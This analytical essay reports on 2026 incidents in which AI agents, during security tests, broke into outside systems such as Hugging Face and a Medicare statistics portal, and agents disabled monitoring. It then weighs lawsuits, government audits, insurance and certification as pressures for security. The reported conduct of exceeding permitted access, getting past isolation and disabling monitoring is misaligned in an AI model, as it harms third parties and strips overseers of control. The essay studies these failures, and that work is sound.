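Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes them partly to a configuration error. The models' instructions described a simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for pursuing their tasks recklessly and discounting evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

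Neither company had effective isolation, but they needed different fixes. Anthropic could easily have caught its error by trying to open an ordinary website from a test machine before starting. OpenAI's machines would have passed that check because they had no direct internet access, and the agents had to get past the barrier. OpenAI needed a second, independent barrier and someone monitoring the agents.

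CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. In each case, the developer ran the test and another organisation suffered the intrusion. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that California was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The complaint is a fair one, and it supports the view that the problem is hard. But a shared problem also weakens the case that customers will discipline careless developers by switching to a safer one. If four competitors have the same kind of failure within a few months, a customer has no obvious alternative. Each developer can also tell its board that it did no worse than the others, an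 excuse that a rule applying to all of them would remove.

### Organisations that use AI

There is much less evidence about organisations that only use AI agents. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain. They note that there is extensive academic work on attacks against AI but relatively few documented attacks on AI systems in use. This is partly because attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords.

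Several well-known cases, including EchoLeak and a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Such an entry leads the supplier to repair its product, which can protect thousands of customers without any action by their CISOs. The entry doesn't record whether a customer then reduced its agent's permissions or added an approval step.

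Security reporting also hides the cases that matter most here, because people who write reports ordinarily assume that an outsider attacked the system and that its operator was the victim. In the Hugging Face case, the operator's own agents were the attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues found no reporting standard for security incidents involving agents. They want reports to record which tools an agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much it could do without a human. With such records, investigators could tell whether a misdirected payment came from a forged invoice, an excessive permission or a careless approval.

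A firm like the caterer would have little reason to publish any of this. If it lost €60,000 to a forged invoice, it could remove the agent's permission to edit bank details and tell no one. That would be a good response, but no researcher would count it. So the scarcity of public cases doesn't show that ordinary firms fail to learn from their mistakes.

### California's suit

Even at OpenAI, the public may know about only some of the incidents. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports that some of the incidents involved access to personally identifying information. The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but outsiders can't assume that the company handled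 them as carefully as those it disclosed.

California brought two claims against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which would violate a law against unfair competition. It also alleges that how the company develops models is a public nuisance, a harm to rights that a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and published detailed reports.

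The two sides also differ about how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that the link emerged the next day when the two companies compared evidence. On either account, OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

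California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which could be a small penalty for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the free computing that METR used. A court could instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum. The state's other demands may matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants binding orders to change the company's practices. An order would turn voluntary promises about monitoring into duties that a judge could enforce.

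### Publicity, law or learning

OpenAI stopped the test and shut down the research model between 20 and 25 July, and on 29 July it announced that it would publish a technical report. A joint letter to OpenAI from several states can't explain the emergency measures or the decision to publish, because it is dated 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). But Hugging Face had made the attack public on 16 July, so OpenAI was acting under the threat of embarrassment from the moment it understood what had happened.

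Legal pressure may have influenced the slower changes. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before the report came out, and California announced its investigation in September. OpenAI's response also involved outside lawyers and experts hired to assist them, so the company already had reason to expect lawsuits when it published its account. Readers therefore have reason to put more trust in the parts that Hugging Face or METR could confirm, though this doesn't make the account false.

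Lawsuits after an incident can also discourage candour. California's complaint quotes OpenAI's own publications about agents that disabled monitoring and about the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Another developer might conclude that it should publish less, much as Timothy Brown's experience at SolarWinds might lead a CISO to write fewer memos. But the complaint also criticises OpenAI for withholding information. If courts punish secrecy more heavily than honest reporting, publishing becomes the safer choice.

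A shared system for reporting incidents would make information about them less dependent on each company's willingness to disclose it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked sharing incident information second in importance among possible improvements to AI security. They also wanted public money for protections that companies cannot justify commercially, which fits the argument from externalities. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and some of the paper's recommendations would increase demand for those services. The authors disclose this, and reviewers without such interests checked the paper.

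### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers arranged for outside evaluations rather than only inviting investigators in after a disaster. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. On 16 November, the day of California's suit, OpenAI announced four outside evaluators, as Mills reported: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The suit can't have prompted the four agreements, because they take longer than a day to negotiate, but the state's investigation might have.

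An assessor who is present all year can do more than one limited to six days and a list of permitted dates. They can compare a company's promises with its actual systems, notice when a threshold changes, and ask why a control is off. For example, METR's October test of OpenAI's monitoring produced findings that customers, insurers and state officials could not have obtained from outside.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, however. A bank examiner works for a government and can set off penalties if a bank refuses to fix a problem. METR can publish a finding but can't order a developer to act on it, and it needs the developer's continued consent for access. The scope of each agreement also limits what an assessor can find. Mills says OpenAI's evaluators monitor systems during testing before release. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was never going to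 be released, so an assessor who examined only future products could have missed it.

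## Government agencies as users of AI: rules, audits and practice

A government can give its own departments binding orders, which an outside evaluator such as METR can't give OpenAI, and it can send in auditors with a legal right to see the departments' records. Its own use of AI is therefore a useful test of regulation. If rules and audits don't produce working controls inside the government, they may not produce them in companies either. The comparison is imperfect because officials and executives have different incentives.

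### What officials gain and lose

A government agency makes no profit from an AI agent, and most of the people it serves can't take their business elsewhere. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) cites the country's privacy regulator, which notes that people can generally choose which companies hold their data but often have no such choice with government agencies. A careless benefits office therefore doesn't lose claimants after a breach the way a careless shop loses customers.

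A chief executive who launches an AI system early may get a bonus or a higher share price, while an agency head gets political credit. When the US government announced new AI rules in April 2025, federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed agencies' "widening gap" in adopting AI largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing (White House, 2025). An agency head who then asks for two more months of security work risks looking like part of the problem. Before such rules, delay was safer because few officials lose their jobs over a project still awaiting approval.

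Fixed budgets make the trade-off harder for agencies. If the catering firm's payment agent saves €96,000 a year, the firm can spend some of that on phone checks. An agency often pays its clerks and its security team from separate budget lines, and the finance ministry may take back whatever the agent saves. The agency's CISO would then have to protect an additional system on the same budget.

A government CISO usually earns less than a private one but also faces less personal risk. US law generally protects federal employees from personal lawsuits over negligence at work, so they have less reason to fear legal bills like Timothy Brown's. Government CISOs may also have more formal power, because a senior official normally has to sign a written authorisation accepting the remaining risk before a federal computer system can operate. Few private CISOs can count on a similar step, though it protects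 the public only if the official is willing to refuse to sign.

### The American rules

The main rules date from 3 April 2025 and still apply. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, orders agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. A third followed on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Management and Budget adopted memorandum*. It deals with political bias in language models and leaves the two earlier memoranda in place. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells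 agencies to check free, open-source models against M-25-21 before using them.

M-25-21 requires safeguards only for "high-impact" AI. ML Strategies, a consultancy, summarises this as AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, privacy, health, safety, or access to housing, credit and jobs. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the agency must also train staff, ensure that humans can intervene, and offer a remedy or appeal to people affected by the system's decisions. The agency must pause or stop using a system that doesn't meet the requirements.

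Agencies had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, 180 days to publish an AI strategy, and a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact systems followed the required practices. Much of this was familiar to agencies. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that at least 57 had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024 under the Biden administration's version of the rules.

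The chief AI officer can also waive the safeguards, after finding in writing that a requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB, as *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains. But the same official is also responsible for promoting AI. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, quotes a White House fact sheet that calls for chief AI officers to be "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The equivalent in the catering firm would be letting the head of finance decide whether the payment agent needs phone checks. OMB, which reviews the waivers, also has orders to speed up adoption.

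Publishing waivers gives the officer a reason to avoid them, because each one is a signed admission that a safeguard is missing. An easier way to avoid one is to decide that the system isn't high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency took the view that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That reading is defensible if a person makes the decision. But if an AI system ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the system has in effect rejected the other 480 by itself, even though it only "supports" the recruiter.

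M-25-21 has a larger gap in how it covers AI agents. It sorts systems by the decisions they affect, but the danger of an agent depends mainly on what it can access. An agent that pays an agency's caterers might not count as high-impact, even if it can edit every supplier's bank details. Vought leaves general information security to older policies and advises agencies to update their authorisation and monitoring procedures for AI "as necessary", so an agency could follow the memorandum closely without giving any of its agents their own identities.

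### What the joint guidance asks of an agency

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which gives much more detailed advice on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners addressed it to governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry.

Under the guidance, an agency should first consider whether it needs an agent at all, because simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process may be less risky than automating it. If the agency still wants an agent, it should use it only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and should never give it broad access. By this standard, the catering firm probably shouldn't use its payment agent in its present form.

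The agency should keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that aren't listed. Agents should get credentials that expire when the job is done. They should not be able to change their own permissions, and a human should review any request to delete records. The agency should also practise responding to a compromised agent.

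Organisations should give AI agents more autonomy gradually, as they perform well. A pensions office might first let an agent sort copies of incoming letters in a sandbox. If that goes well, the office could let it sort the real letters, and later draft replies for a clerk to send. After a serious error, the office would move it back a step. This takes time, as the five countries openly accept. They want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

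That advice is hard to reconcile with an order to adopt AI faster. The American agencies that helped write the guidance belong to the same government that issued M-25-21. According to the guidance, agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure, and these tasks are unlikely to all be low-risk. A CISO can cite the guidance, but it is only advice, while the memorandum is an order from the president's budget office.

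The guidance also lists dozens of practices without ranking them by cost or effect. A small agency with two security specialists can't do them all and gets little help in deciding which to do first. The five countries also warn that current evaluation methods can miss critical flaws, which makes it nearly impossible to confirm reliably that an agent is secure. An auditor could check whether an agency keeps a register of its agents, but would find it much harder to certify that those agents are safe.

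### American inventories and audits

Most federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than twice the previous year's total, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The increase may reflect much greater use of AI or more complete counting.

The total number of reported uses is a poor measure of security, because a tool that helps decide disability claims and one that sorts maintenance requests each count as one use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also lets agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. This reduces paperwork, but thousands of employees could be using an assistant with access to their email, and the inventory wouldn't show how any office had configured it.

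In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that many agencies struggled to compile their AI inventories. GAO compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the requirements. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of them to correct their inventories, because required information was missing or the data didn't follow the instructions. The audit shows that a legal duty to report did not by itself produce reliable reports, but it predates M-25-21 and so doesn't show how well agencies follow the current rules.

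Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside individual departments, can look more closely at how their departments use AI. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department had appointed a chief AI officer, issued guidance on AI and set up several working groups. The inspector general still made 20 recommendations, many of them about putting plans into practice and tracking how the department used AI.

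### Britain's change from self-assessment to testing

British evidence comes closer to measuring which security controls departments have adopted. Departments used to assess their own cyber security. In 2023 the government introduced GovAssure, under which independent assessors examine departments' most important systems. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that assessors reviewed 58 critical systems and found significant gaps, with several basic controls still immature. The assessments cover ordinary IT and don't measure controls on AI agents, but weaknesses in a system also affect any agent connected to it.

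The National Audit Office also counted at least 228 outdated systems and found that the government didn't know how vulnerable they were. Least privilege is hard to apply to an old system that offers only full access or none. Staff shortages slow repairs. In 2023–24, one in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled by a temporary worker.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reached similar conclusions about AI in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). It estimated that 28% of central government systems were outdated in 2024, and that 21 of the 72 in the highest risk category still had no funding for repairs. Repairing those 21 looks like the kind of specific, neglected precaution that Dourado wanted to see, although here the state is neglecting its own systems. An agency that can't raise its own budget may leave a known weakness unrepaired for years, even if the repair would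 be worth far more than it costs.

The committee also found that central departments had published few records of the algorithmic tools they use, although they are required to do so. The public register held only 33 records by January 2025. That month, the government published a voluntary code of practice for AI security, with 13 principles covering matters such as staff training, secure design and monitoring.

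### Australia's audits of Services Australia

Services Australia runs Australia's welfare payments and Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It has been audited in detail several times, though never about AI. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined how Services Australia and the financial crime agency AUSTRAC managed cyber security incidents. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that both had "partly effective" arrangements and that neither was well placed to keep working or recover after a major attack. Both agencies accepted the audit's recommendations.

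A later privacy audit of Services Australia was more revealing because it covered what happened in practice. Over three years, the agency completed 57 privacy assessments and had 6,042 privacy incidents, or five to six a day. It reported 89 serious breaches to the regulator in 2024–25, up from 50 the year before. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* adds that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. It had also published just 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols, which explain how it compares people's records across databases.

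Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* commits the agency to AI that is "human-centric, safe, responsible, transparent, fair, ethical and legal". An auditor can confirm that the agency published the statement and reviews it every year, but nobody could test this commitment the way auditors tested the deadline for processing breaches.

### The Medicare statistics portal

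In June 2026 an AI agent gained unauthorised access to one of Services Australia's systems. The agent belonged to OpenAI, so rules on the government's own AI would not have prevented the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a review of the case describes a non-public OpenAI model that engaged in "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task".

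Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using documents released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patients' records or personal information.

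Services Australia learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI reported it 83 days later. OpenAI had found the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, and took another 29 days to send an email. The email went to a public inbox for security tips at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Services Australia's security staff first saw it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, during what the documents call a "daily sweep". A daily check should have found it sooner. The agency had a reporting channel, a procedure for reading it and a security centre staffed around the clock, but didn't coordinate them.

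The staff moved faster once they read the email. They began checking the flaw on Monday, when the agency's CISO, Garrett McDonald, alerted other technology executives, and confirmed it on Tuesday. But the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. The flaw was in a statistics website and looked like routine work for a security team, but nobody had a procedure for telling ministers that an AI system had found and used it by itself.

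PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* reached much the same view. It found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in timing and method, and that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but none designed to recognise an incident like this. Senior officials wrote the review about their own government, and it is fairly candid. It describes the incident as more important for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for the immediate damage.

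Publicity had quick effects here, as it did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that by the end of September the government had ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems. In November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Several are only for officials to "consider" or "explore" a measure, however, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations neither created a duty to report incidents nor set a date for creating one.

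### Documents, waivers and controls

In all three countries, internal rules have most clearly produced documents and job titles, and the documents were often incomplete. The number of waivers is a poor measure of compliance, because an agency with none may have protected all its high-impact systems or may have classified hardly any as high-impact. There is little evidence that the rules have led agencies to put working controls on AI agents, since even Britain's tests covered only ordinary IT.

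The paperwork still has value, because an auditor can't check the permissions of an agent that nobody has listed. The public knows how rarely Services Australia processed breaches on time only because a law set a deadline and an auditor had the power to check it. Few private companies have to let anyone publish such a figure. The rules that produced useful evidence set a deadline or required an outside test, while rules that required a strategy or a statement mostly produced little beyond the document itself. Nobody has compared similar agencies with and without a rule on AI agents, so the effect of such a rule on their security remains a matter of judgement.

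### What auditors can't see

The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, explains which AI materials count as federal records. Officials who use AI only for "personal convenience" don't have to follow the rules on keeping records, according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). This spares agencies from archiving small requests, such as fixing a paragraph's grammar. But if an assistant with access to an official's files follows a hidden instruction during one of those tasks, an auditor may find no trace of it a year later. The guidance covers only records law, so an agency can still require logs for security reasons.

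An audit of an agency's own AI also misses AI run by outsiders. An inventory of Services Australia's systems would not have included the agent that broke into its portal, nor would it include shadow AI.

The largest gap is in defence and intelligence. M-25-21 doesn't apply to AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies don't have to publish AI strategies. GAO left the Department of Defense out of its 2023 review because it had recently covered that department separately. Defence and intelligence agencies face at least as much pressure to adopt AI as civilian agencies do. In June 2026 President Trump directed national security agencies to move faster on AI and to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Inspectors general and members of Congress can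 examine some of these systems in secret. If they find that an AI agent has far too much access, the public and the civilian agencies that use the same model may never learn of it.

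## Insurance, customer demands and investor reactions as pressure for security

Few private companies have an auditor with the legal right to publish how well they handle breaches, but every company needs money from others, who can make demands in return. An insurer can charge more or refuse cover, a large customer can buy from a competitor, and investors can sell their shares. If these groups insisted that companies protect their AI agents well, new laws would be much less necessary.

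### How an insurer can reward security

The start-up in the earlier Gordon-Loeb example has only €2 million to lose, although its agent could cause €20 million of harm. It spends €100,000 on security, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach. Suppose it must now insure the full €20 million, and the insurer inspects its security and charges a premium equal to the expected loss. At its current security spending, the premium would be €2 million. Spending €532,000 would cut the breach probability to 3.2% and the premium to about €632,000. The extra €432,000 of security saves the start-up nearly €1.4 million in premiums, so it chooses the socially best amount even though it is no richer than before.

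The start-up wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because security and insurance together cost it almost €1.2 million, while without insurance its security spending and its own expected losses come to €300,000. The insurer also has to be able to assess the start-up's security. If it charged every client the same premium, the start-up would have no financial reason to spend anything on security. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage.

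Insurers limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the client and by attaching conditions. The catering firm's insurer might make the firm pay the first €10,000 of any loss, and cover forged invoices only if a clerk phones suppliers to confirm new bank details. Such a condition reduces theft only if the insurer checks compliance beforehand. If it checks only after a theft, the condition just gives it a reason not to pay.

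### When insurance acts like regulation

Insurance can therefore make firms more or less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a way to predict which. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance but did not fund the research.

Insurance can reduce harm only if firms would take too little care without it. They may do so because they are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, under pressure from competitors, overconfident, or expecting a government bailout. If firms would already take enough care, moral hazard can only make matters worse. Insurers must also have the means and the motive to prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

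On this basis, Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't customers. Customers can already punish a company whose product harms them, so an insurer can add less in those cases. Research on pollution insurance fits this view. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms more careless or helped only slightly, but insurance for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the harm. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophic AI accident is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. He published this example about seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

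Security is difficult for insurers because attackers respond to what companies do. A criminal may demand a larger ransom from a company that has ransomware insurance, and a company that improves its defences may only divert the attacker to another company. Competition can also discourage insurers from paying to make a client safer, because a rival can then offer that client a lower premium.

Another weakness of liability insurance is that it covers legal claims rather than harm itself, so an insurer can reduce claims either by preventing breaches or by making them harder to sue over. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help firms conceal damaging information. This gives the CISO another reason not to write the memo about the payment agent's permissions. Trout therefore prefers clear and strict liability rules, which leave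 less to argue about in court and make prevention a better investment.

### The influence of cyber insurance so far

Cyber insurance has existed for decades, so it gives some idea of what to expect for AI. In the UK survey by DSIT and the Home Office, 47% of businesses said they had some cover against cyber risks, but only 10% had a separate cyber policy. Another 22% didn't know whether they were insured, even though interviewers had asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. If that person doesn't know about a policy, it is unlikely to affect how the business protects itself.

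Businesses without cyber insurance were more likely to be unaware of it (39%) than to say it was too expensive (19%). A large transport company had considered insurance but decided to invest in recovering quickly instead, because it valued that more than "an insurance lump of money afterwards". That could be a good decision for the company, but recovering quickly would not help a customer whose data had leaked.

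Two interviews suggest that insurers influence some organisations, though they don't show how common this is. One charity said that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials, the British government's certificate for basic security. Another had never found the certificate very useful but was considering the stricter version because insurers increasingly request it.

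Discounts alone probably won't pay for many controls. According to Trout, cyber premiums typically run from 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout, or €500 to €5,000 a year for €1 million of cover. Even a 20% discount on the highest of these premiums would save the catering firm only €1,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for 180 hours of phone calls to suppliers. Refusing to insure the firm would be a much stronger threat, particularly if its customers or bank required insurance.

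Most cyber policies also have low limits or exclude catastrophes, but a few major insurers write large policies and invest in modelling attacks and helping clients prevent them. A bank with €200 million of cover can therefore expect far more attention from its insurer than a firm of 400 people, which will probably get a questionnaire.

### Exclusions for AI

Many insurers are currently more interested in avoiding AI risk than in pricing it. ISO, part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording for many American insurance policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three new ISO clauses to general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures people or damages property. According to Verisk, as reported in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, the broadest clause removes cover for bodily injury,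 property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products and finished work.

Five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these clauses or their own versions by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). The headline goes further than the article's evidence, a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in state filings. A filing allows an insurer to use a clause but doesn't show how many policies contain it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Jergler, thought in the summer that wider use would likely follow the growing number of filings.

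These clauses exclude harm that arose out of generative AI, however good the company's security is, so a company that tests its agent every week loses the same cover as one that has never checked its agent's permissions. They could also apply to shadow AI, the tools employees use without approval. If an employee used an unapproved chatbot to write safety instructions and someone got hurt, the company might discover the gap in its insurance only when it made a claim.

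An exclusion removes moral hazard, since the company has to pay for the harm itself. That gives a rich company a good reason to be careful, but it changes little for the €2 million start-up, whose victims lose the insurer, the only party that could have paid them. Replacement cover is hard to find. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, was available to fill the gap.

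General liability insurance wouldn't pay for the catering firm's stolen €60,000 in any case, because it doesn't cover money stolen from the policyholder. The firm would need a cyber or crime policy, which may be unclear about AI. A report described in Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found a divided market with no clear standard and warned that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading to professional liability policies and that most brokers' clients haven't checked their cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new clauses exclude.

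The exclusions could be a first step towards a better market. Trout expects insurers to exclude AI from ordinary policies and then sell AI coverage as an add-on or a separate policy, with questions and prices specific to AI. Cyber insurance also began with narrow policies and many exclusions, but it took decades to expand, and companies are already deploying AI agents.

### Customers who ask for certificates

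Large customers may be a more immediate source of pressure. In the UK survey, the share of large businesses requiring suppliers to have a security certificate or accreditation rose from 21% to 41% in a year. The share requiring Cyber Essentials in particular rose from 10% to 26%. Over the same year, the share of businesses that held Cyber Essentials themselves rose from 21% to 35% among large businesses and from 5% to 12% among small ones.

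These increases probably reinforce each other. A small information and communications business told government interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it". A single large customer can have this effect on hundreds of suppliers.

The survey reached few large businesses, so the size of the change is uncertain. By a rough calculation, the share of businesses requiring certificates could have risen by anywhere from 10 to 30 percentage points. Even 10 points would be a big change for one year, but it might not last, since small businesses' risk assessments also jumped in one survey and fell back in the next.

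More certificates don't necessarily mean more security. In the same survey, 70% of large businesses reported controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, twice the share that held the certificate. The number of certified large businesses could therefore double without any of them adding a control. The new certificates would still help buyers tell which suppliers have the controls.

Most businesses don't press their suppliers on security. Only 11% of businesses require certificates from suppliers, and 22% consider security to a large extent when they buy software. Among medium-sized businesses, the share that do so rose from 43% to 54% in a year. Small buyers can benefit from the demands of large ones, since a supplier that fixes its accounting software for a bank usually fixes it for everyone. But those demands won't stop a small firm from giving its own AI agent permission to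 edit bank details.

### What a certificate proves about an AI agent

The basic Cyber Essentials certificate relies on the organisation's own answers, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds an outside technical test. Only 12% of large businesses hold Plus. Neither certificate is designed to test what an AI agent could be tricked into doing with its legitimate access, so the catering firm could pass in all five areas and still pay a forged invoice.

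Certificates for AI are newer. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and risk assessments. A certificate under this standard shows that the organisation has a system for making decisions about AI, but not that a particular agent is safe. Trout's employer offers a certificate for individual agents, called AIUC-1, which includes technical tests. This comes closer to what a buyer needs to know, but like any test of an agent, it soon goes out of date.

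Buyers and insurers would be easier to persuade if certified firms clearly suffered fewer losses. The British government has publicised a figure of 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls. But organisations that choose to get certified are probably more careful in other ways too, so it's unclear how much of the difference the controls caused. The government could find out by offering free certification to a randomly chosen half of a large group of applicants and comparing the two halves' claims over the next few years.

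Certification also has costs beyond the fee. A large manufacturer said its machines depend on old software that wouldn't comply. If its customers insisted on the certificate, it might have to replace working machines or lose those customers, even if it had already isolated the machines from the rest of its network.

### Governments as customers

Governments can also demand security through their purchasing. Britain has required Cyber Essentials for some government contracts since 2014. This needs no new powers over private companies, because a supplier can decline the contract. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that government requirements can become industry standards when private buyers copy them. A developer can also advertise to cautious corporate customers that the government trusts its product.

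Governments have reasons to care about harm to outsiders, which private customers may ignore. CNAS expects governments to give more weight to catastrophic risks than any other buyer. But a requirement's effect depends on how well officials check compliance, and many agencies have trouble keeping an accurate list of their own AI systems.

A government can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards. CNAS points out that governments may press developers to loosen protections for military or police work, and gives the contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an example. A buyer may want a system to be reliable for its own purposes without necessarily wanting limits that protect other people from how the system is used.

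### Share prices after breaches

Investors can react faster than insurers or customers. Researchers measure how investors react to a security breach with event studies, which estimate how the company's shares would have moved without the breach. They attribute the rest of the movement around the announcement to the breach. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that breached companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days, and that shares in companies that sell security products rose.

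Later studies mostly found smaller effects. Kamiya and colleagues found that share prices fell about 1% over three days when attackers took personal financial information. They also found that shareholders lost far more than the direct costs of the attack, which suggests that investors expected lost sales or a damaged reputation.

For a company worth €10 billion, a 1% fall in the share price is a loss of €100 million. If a control reduced the chance of a breach that causes such a loss by one percentage point a year, shareholders should be willing to pay up to €1 million a year for it for that reason alone. A chief executive may be less concerned, because a large company's shares can easily move by 1% on an ordinary day. An event study also can't show whether the loss lasts, because after a few weeks too much other news has affected the price.

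Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records, suffered a much larger fall. After it disclosed in September 2017 a breach that affected about 147 million people, its shares lost roughly a third of their value in just over a week and took about two years to recover. Most of the victims had never chosen to deal with Equifax, which gets its data from banks and other lenders. Investors had good reason to expect lawsuits and penalties, so the fall need not mean that they cared about harm to outsiders. A share price reflects such harm only to the extent that the company will have to pay for it, which depends largely on the law.

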